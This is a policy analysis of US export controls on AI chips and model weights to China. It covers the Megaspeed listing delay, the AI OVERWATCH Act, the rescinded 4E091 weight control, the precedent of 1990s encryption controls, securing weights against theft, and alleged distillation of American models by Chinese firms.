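Lutnick has reportedly argued that China's reliance on American AI technology could serve US interests. Nvidia and AMD say that overly broad restrictions push China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. These arguments rest largely on software, because a developer who has written programs for Nvidia's chips must adapt and retest them to use Huawei's. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei earns less, fewer programmers learn Huawei's tools, and Washington can threaten to cut off an industry that has no good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

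Opponents answer that the H200 gives China the capability the controls were meant to deny it. Chinese chips can't yet match the H200 for training large models, especially when developers use it with Nvidia's software.

How much computing power China gains from H200 sales depends on whether the H200s replace Chinese chips or add to them. Suppose Nvidia sells China 100,000 H200s, and a Huawei chip has half an H200's computing power. If the buyers would otherwise have bought 200,000 Huawei chips, and Huawei makes that many fewer, China's total computing power stays the same and Huawei loses the revenue. If Huawei sells every chip it can make either way, China gains the computing power of all 100,000 H200s. Huawei couldn't meet demand in 2026, so the second case is closer to the truth for now.

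China's import policy weakens the dependence argument further. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Companies would then use American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while Huawei kept a protected market for the rest. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only over future deliveries, because the chips already sold will run for years.

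ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. These orders are the best evidence of dependence on Nvidia, since they suggest that Chinese companies still want its hardware. Washington could take that as a reason to keep allowing sales of weaker chips, but the orders don't show that selling the H200 slows Huawei down.

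### When bargaining delays a listing

Trade bargaining can lead a president to loosen a rule publicly. It can also weaken a rule that remains in force if officials delay enforcing it, which may be less visible.

On 16 November 2026 reporters asked Trump about Lutnick's failure to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. "He might've delayed it," Trump said, according to a reporter's post quoted in Townhall's *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* (2026). Otherwise, he said, "you could have a blow up with China", and he would decide himself. BIS listed the company a week later.

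International Business Times UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* summarises a longer Axios account based on unnamed sources. According to that account, White House and intelligence officials had pressed for action since autumn 2025, but Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions. Kessler, who runs BIS, reportedly told officials it was "a decision for the secretary". Secretary of State Marco Rubio had a memorandum about Megaspeed delivered to Lutnick in May, just before Trump travelled to Beijing.

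The Commerce Department denies one part of this account, a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick in the White House, and has not accepted the claim that it delayed deliberately. Trump was guessing at someone else's motives, and his sources may have been the same news reports, so his remark isn't an admission. The year without new listings, which began at about the time of the Busan truce, is stronger evidence. Worry about one investigation can't explain why BIS stopped all new listings. A general reluctance to upset China could explain it, but so could a shortage of staff.

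Delays like this reduce deterrence even if investigators do their job well. In the earlier calculation, a 14% chance of being caught was enough to deter a smuggler who earned a 50% premium. Suppose investigators find 25% of smugglers in time to seize the goods, but officials shelve half of the cases to protect trade talks. The effective rate falls to 12.5%, and smuggling becomes profitable again. ZTE's reprieve in 2018 followed a public penalty, but outsiders can't tell how often officials quietly shelve cases, because those cases leave no public record.

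### The satellite precedent

Opponents of strict controls often warn that foreign rivals will take over the market, and point to American satellites. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some rockets failed, two of the companies helped Chinese engineers investigate, and members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve China's missiles. In the 1998 defence bill, Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts to the list of military goods. From 1999 their makers needed a State Department licence to sell them to almost any country, including allies.

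Companies obeyed, and American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets. But a French-led manufacturer began to offer satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them, starting in 2005. Estimates of the drop in the American share of the world market range from about 20 to nearly 50 percentage points, depending on the years and what is counted. The controls caused only part of that drop, because the telecoms bust of 2000 cut orders and European governments supported their own manufacturers. Congress let the president move satellites off the military list in 2013, but kept the ban on exports to China.

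The comparison with AI chips is weak in two ways. European companies could already build good satellites when the rule took effect, while Huawei can't make enough chips for China. The satellite rule also made it harder for customers everywhere to buy from American companies, while the main chip controls leave most of the world market open. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, while selling very little in China.

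The satellite precedent fits better where the newer controls affect friendly customers. A Malaysian data-centre company waiting for a licence, or a Gulf buyer who distrusts tracking software, is in much the same position as a European satellite operator in 2000. These customers have no comparable alternative to American chips today, but they may have one in the 2030s if Huawei starts exporting in large numbers. The satellite rule lasted about 15 years partly because Congress had written it into law, so officials who saw the damage could not change it.

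### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would bind the president

Congress now wants to use the defence bill to limit the president's discretion again. The AI OVERWATCH Act exists in two main forms. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modelled his version on the way Congress reviews large arms sales. It would work like this, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*:

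1. A chip company applies to the Commerce Department for a licence to sell advanced chips to China.
2. If Commerce intends to approve certain licences, it notifies congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand.
3. Congress can block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within that time.

The president can veto a joint resolution, and he presumably would if his administration wanted the sale. Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. It has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. Trump vetoed three such resolutions in 2019, and the Senate failed to override him. Notice would still make a sale public before it happened and give opponents a month to object.

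A ban written into law would constrain Trump more tightly. Eastland reports that the version in the defence bill, which Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren sponsor in the Senate, aims to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it becomes law in December 2026, it could expire as early as June 2028. Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, when the chips will no longer be the most advanced, so the ban might expire before he wanted to allow them. It also wouldn't cover the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell.

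The activist Laura Loomer objected in January that Mast's bill "yanks control" of chip exports away from Trump and gives Congress a veto (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a similar criticism. Mast replied that these were Nvidia's talking points. Loomer is right that the bill would take some control away from the president, but a joint resolution is a weaker veto than she implies.

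Losing that discretion could even help the president in negotiations. China has less to gain from withholding rare earths if he cannot release Blackwell chips in return. But China might withhold them anyway, and he would then have one less thing to offer. Since the H20 came back on sale soon after China restricted magnets, the argument for removing his discretion seems stronger.

But neither version would have sped up the Megaspeed listing, because reviewing licences before approval doesn't help when officials fail to list a company, open an investigation or send an inspector. Congress could set deadlines for those decisions, or require BIS to explain in writing why it rejected other agencies' requests for a listing.

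### Where the defence bill stands

A related proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. It passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the previous defence bill, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it and the White House objected. In July 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act was added to the Senate's new defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. The House version had no comparable provisions. In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get the OVERWATCH language removed and the Chip Security Act changed.

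The scandal over Jensen Huang weakened Nvidia's position in Congress, and the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to include all three bills. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing machines to a requirement for American permission. They had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

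Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century. The Korea Times reports that the White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centres to the OVERWATCH Act but had not endorsed the three bills by November. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defence bill to get its military spending (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). If Trump signs in December, China will have only a few weeks to decide how to respond before most of its suspensions expire on 10 January.

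## Can model weights be controlled like chips?

The bills before Congress deal with chips and the machines that make them. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but anyone who gets the finished weights can skip the training.

### One terabyte

Smuggling a server moves it from one owner to another. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and the copy works exactly as well. Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at 8 bits each, takes up

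10¹² × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 1 terabyte

A one-gigabit-per-second line can send a one-terabyte file of model weights in about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The file also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

Stopping half of chip smuggling roughly halves the number of chips that arrive, but one stolen copy of a model's weights can supply every later user. If a developer stops 90% of theft attempts and faces ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To get that chance below 5%, the developer would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts.

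Chip controls only partly limit what a thief can do with the file. Eight H200s have 1.13 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the file with a little working space. They would cost $12 an hour at the $1.50 per chip per hour that a Chinese university paid. A thief with one such server could study the model, remove its safeguards or set it to work on a few hard problems, but would need thousands of chips to serve millions of customers.

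### Classification 4E091

The United States has written only one export control specifically for model weights, under the code 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in January 2025 as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations, including any later fine-tuning.

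BIS showed how to count them for a simple model. Each parameter takes about two operations when the model processes a piece of training data and four more when the training program corrects the model, so

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of data

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each one. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reaching the threshold with H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for three months.

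Above the threshold, a developer needed a licence to send weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for the 18 favoured allies and denial everywhere else. Companies from the United States and those allies could store weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. It justified the strict policy by noting that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion would be hard to contain.

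The exemptions were broad:

- Published weights, which anyone can download, fell outside the control.
- So did closed models less capable than the best published one.
- Developers could train a published model further without bringing it under control, within limits. (The list entry allowed 2.5 × 10²⁵ extra operations and the introduction to the rule only 2 × 10²⁵, or in either case 25% of the total if that was higher.)
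- Customers could keep using the most advanced models over the internet, because they receive answers and not the weights.

The second exemption would have loosened the control over time. Whenever anyone published a stronger model, American developers could have exported closed models up to roughly that level. A Chinese company could therefore have ended the control on weaker American models by publishing a better one.

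Nobody had to comply with the rule, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it planned to rescind it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. We therefore can't tell whether developers would have obeyed it or whether it would have kept weights out of China.

Control 4E091 never required a model to be superhuman. The 2025 entry referred to "an artificial intelligence model". Some accounts of its removal can mislead on this point, such as Holland & Knight's, which follows the vocabulary of the November 2026 rule and describes 4E091 as a control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights".

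### When encryption was a munition

The US government had tried to control the export of files before. Until 1996 American law treated most encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In practice companies could sell mass-market programs abroad only with weak keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. He did it in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

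Much stronger software was already abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

Printed books were exempt, which made the rules look absurd. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. PGP's supporters later printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

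Daniel Bernstein argued in court that requiring him to get a licence to publish his code violated his freedom of speech, and a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the constitution protects source code as speech, but it left open whether the controls were lawful.

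The government argued that code performs functions as well as conveying information. BIS still makes a similar argument in its list of controlled goods, where it explains that encryption software is included "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value".

President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996. In January 2000, Commerce let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition probably influenced this change more than the lawsuits did, since no final court ruling had gone against the government. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so foreign buyers could get strong encryption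 elsewhere if American companies couldn't sell it to them.

The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, and some of the damage lasted. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened "export" keys, which let attackers break into connections that users thought were secure.

People who doubt that governments can control weights often cite this history. It fits in some respects.

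| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Weights of a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Minutes, at almost no cost | Hours, at almost no cost |
| Making an equivalent | One skilled programmer | Thousands of chips for months |
| Who already had it | Many foreign companies and universities | The developer and its hosting partners |
| What the maker wants | To sell copies abroad | To keep the file secret and sell access |
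| What a user needs | An ordinary computer | At least one AI server |

The most important difference from encryption is the maker's interest. Encryption companies made money by distributing copies, so they lobbied against the rules. A developer of closed models loses its business if the weights get out, so it would want to guard them even without an export control. Bapat and Kwon describe a government that hesitates to enforce controls because enforcement hurts its own firms, and that problem is much weaker here.

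Companies that publish their weights would have a speech argument too, though perhaps a weaker one than Bernstein's, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read a trillion numbers. BIS avoided having to test this in court by exempting published weights.

### Guarding the file

Customs officers can't stop a download, so most of the protection has to come from the developer's own security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

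| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those same states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

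Only levels 4 and 5 are really relevant to keeping weights from China's government. A level-4 operation would cost about as much as 300 B200 chips and could steal a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train.

The laboratories don't claim to be that secure. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 and still applied them to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. But it designed that standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded states that specifically target the company. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is the company's own account, though a company has little reason to understate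 its security.

One of Anthropic's measures is to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the file is so large, a limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch the two-hour copy to more than nine days, giving security staff time to notice. The limit has to be low enough to slow a theft but high enough to let the model's answers reach customers. It would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card.

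Staff can also copy secrets that are much smaller than model weights. In January 2026 a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while involved with technology companies in China. He copied text into a notes program on his laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. Although he took documents rather than weights, the case suggests how an employee with legitimate access can get around defences against outsiders.

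Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But BIS exempted employees of American and favoured allied companies from its 2025 control on model weights, presumably because AI laboratories rely on foreign researchers. A nationality rule would also have missed Americans recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Giving fewer employees access to the complete weights file, and recording what they do with it, would address the risk from both foreign employees and recruited Americans.

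Hosting a model abroad creates more copies of its weights to guard. If a developer serves customers from a data centre in Malaysia, the weights have to be on the machines there while the model runs. The 2025 rule would have required specific security measures at such sites from January 2026. With the rule gone, BIS could attach similar conditions when it licenses chips for foreign data centres. But American companies don't need the new country licence for their own sites in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries, and those sites are among the most likely places abroad to find closed American weights. BIS could make security a condition of that exemption.

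Cloud companies can check customers who train models as well as those who run them. If a foreign company trains a model on rented chips in Virginia and downloads the weights, they leave the country without theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* text added a red flag for computing providers whose foreign customers train models this way. A provider can easily see a training run that uses 32,000 chips, and it has weeks to ask who the customer is before the weights are ready to download.

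### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can also copy some of what a model does without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the "student") on the answers of another (the "teacher"). It works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a large set of questions, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher through an ordinary paid account and saves the answers.
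3. It discards the bad answers, often by running the code or checking the result.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining ones.

Companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the output of their own larger ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how well this can work. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger R1, and the smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and gets rewards for correct answers.

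American labs say Chinese companies are doing this with their models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to get around its access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

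| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

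The three companies didn't immediately respond to journalists. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation about OpenAI's models in 2025, when scientists reviewed its R1 paper for the journal *Nature*. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web data used to train it could include text generated by other companies' models.

Anthropic competes with these companies and used the episode to argue for chip controls. It said it had identified them from internet addresses, account details and information from other companies, but it didn't publish the underlying records. Its exchange counts could be accurate even if it attributed the exchanges to the wrong company.

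Even if the figures are accurate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples in its own R1 experiment, so they can't explain much of its progress. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times the number of R1 examples and could plausibly have made a real difference.

Distillation is also cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 pieces of text and the companies paid $15 per million pieces, all 16.5 million exchanges would have cost about $500,000, the price of 16 of the AI chips in the Super Micro case. A company still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, so distillation can't replace computing power, but it does let the company get more out of the chips it has.

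BIS considered training on another model's output, but its 2025 rule would barely have affected the practice. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train that closed model. But at 2,000 tokens each, 16.5 million exchanges come to 33 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the data used to train DeepSeek's V3. A new model could train on that text several times and remain far below 10%. If the developer published the new model's weights, the exemption for published models would have applied anyway.

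Stopping distillation therefore depends largely on checking customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 requests each, which a busy programmer could exceed, so a limit per account would mostly inconvenience honest users. Developers can look for groups of accounts that share a payment method or send similar questions. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% Chinese-owned from using its services, wherever they operate. BIS's suspended affiliates rule contains a similar ownership test.

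In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He said the government would share information with American developers and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a bill that month to identify and penalise foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models.

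Such a company already needs a licence for the best AI chips, so putting it on the Entity List would mainly affect its purchases of ordinary American computers and software. Penalizing the resellers may work better if they are in third countries, because they need American cloud services and dollar payments to stay in business.

### What open-weight models leave to protect

In July 2025 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The file is about one terabyte, the same size as the file in the earlier calculation, and anyone can download it. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish the weights of strong models. American export law can't keep those weights from anyone, and a Chinese company that has them doesn't need to steal an American model of the same quality.

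Controls on American weights can protect only the lead that the best closed American models have over the best models China can already use. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If that continues, a thief who steals a leading model gains about seven months, while a smuggled chip can be useful for years.

A short lead makes weights easier to protect in one way, because a developer only has to keep them secret until its rivals have something as good. But the lead may be larger than average in particular skills, and seven months could matter a great deal if the stolen model is unusually good at finding security flaws. The thief could also train the stolen model further, or distil it without paying for access or using false accounts. The case for protection is strongest for models that a developer has finished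 but not yet released, because a rival can't distil those through a paid account.

Extending controls to published American weights would be harder to justify while Chinese companies publish comparable models. Foreign users would switch to the Chinese models, much as encryption buyers in the 1990s and satellite operators after 1999 switched to non-American suppliers. The argument against controls would weaken if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025.

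BIS accepted much of this in 2025, when it concluded that the benefits of published weights outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no published model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Its reasoning also depended on published models remaining weaker than closed ones. If a published model could seriously help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, an export control introduced after its release would come too late, because people around the world would already have copies.

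Chip controls can limit large-scale use of a model even when anyone can download its weights, because running the model still takes hardware. A company in Shanghai can download Kimi K2 in an afternoon and run it on one server with eight H200s. If that server can handle 200 users at a time, serving a million at once would take 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips.
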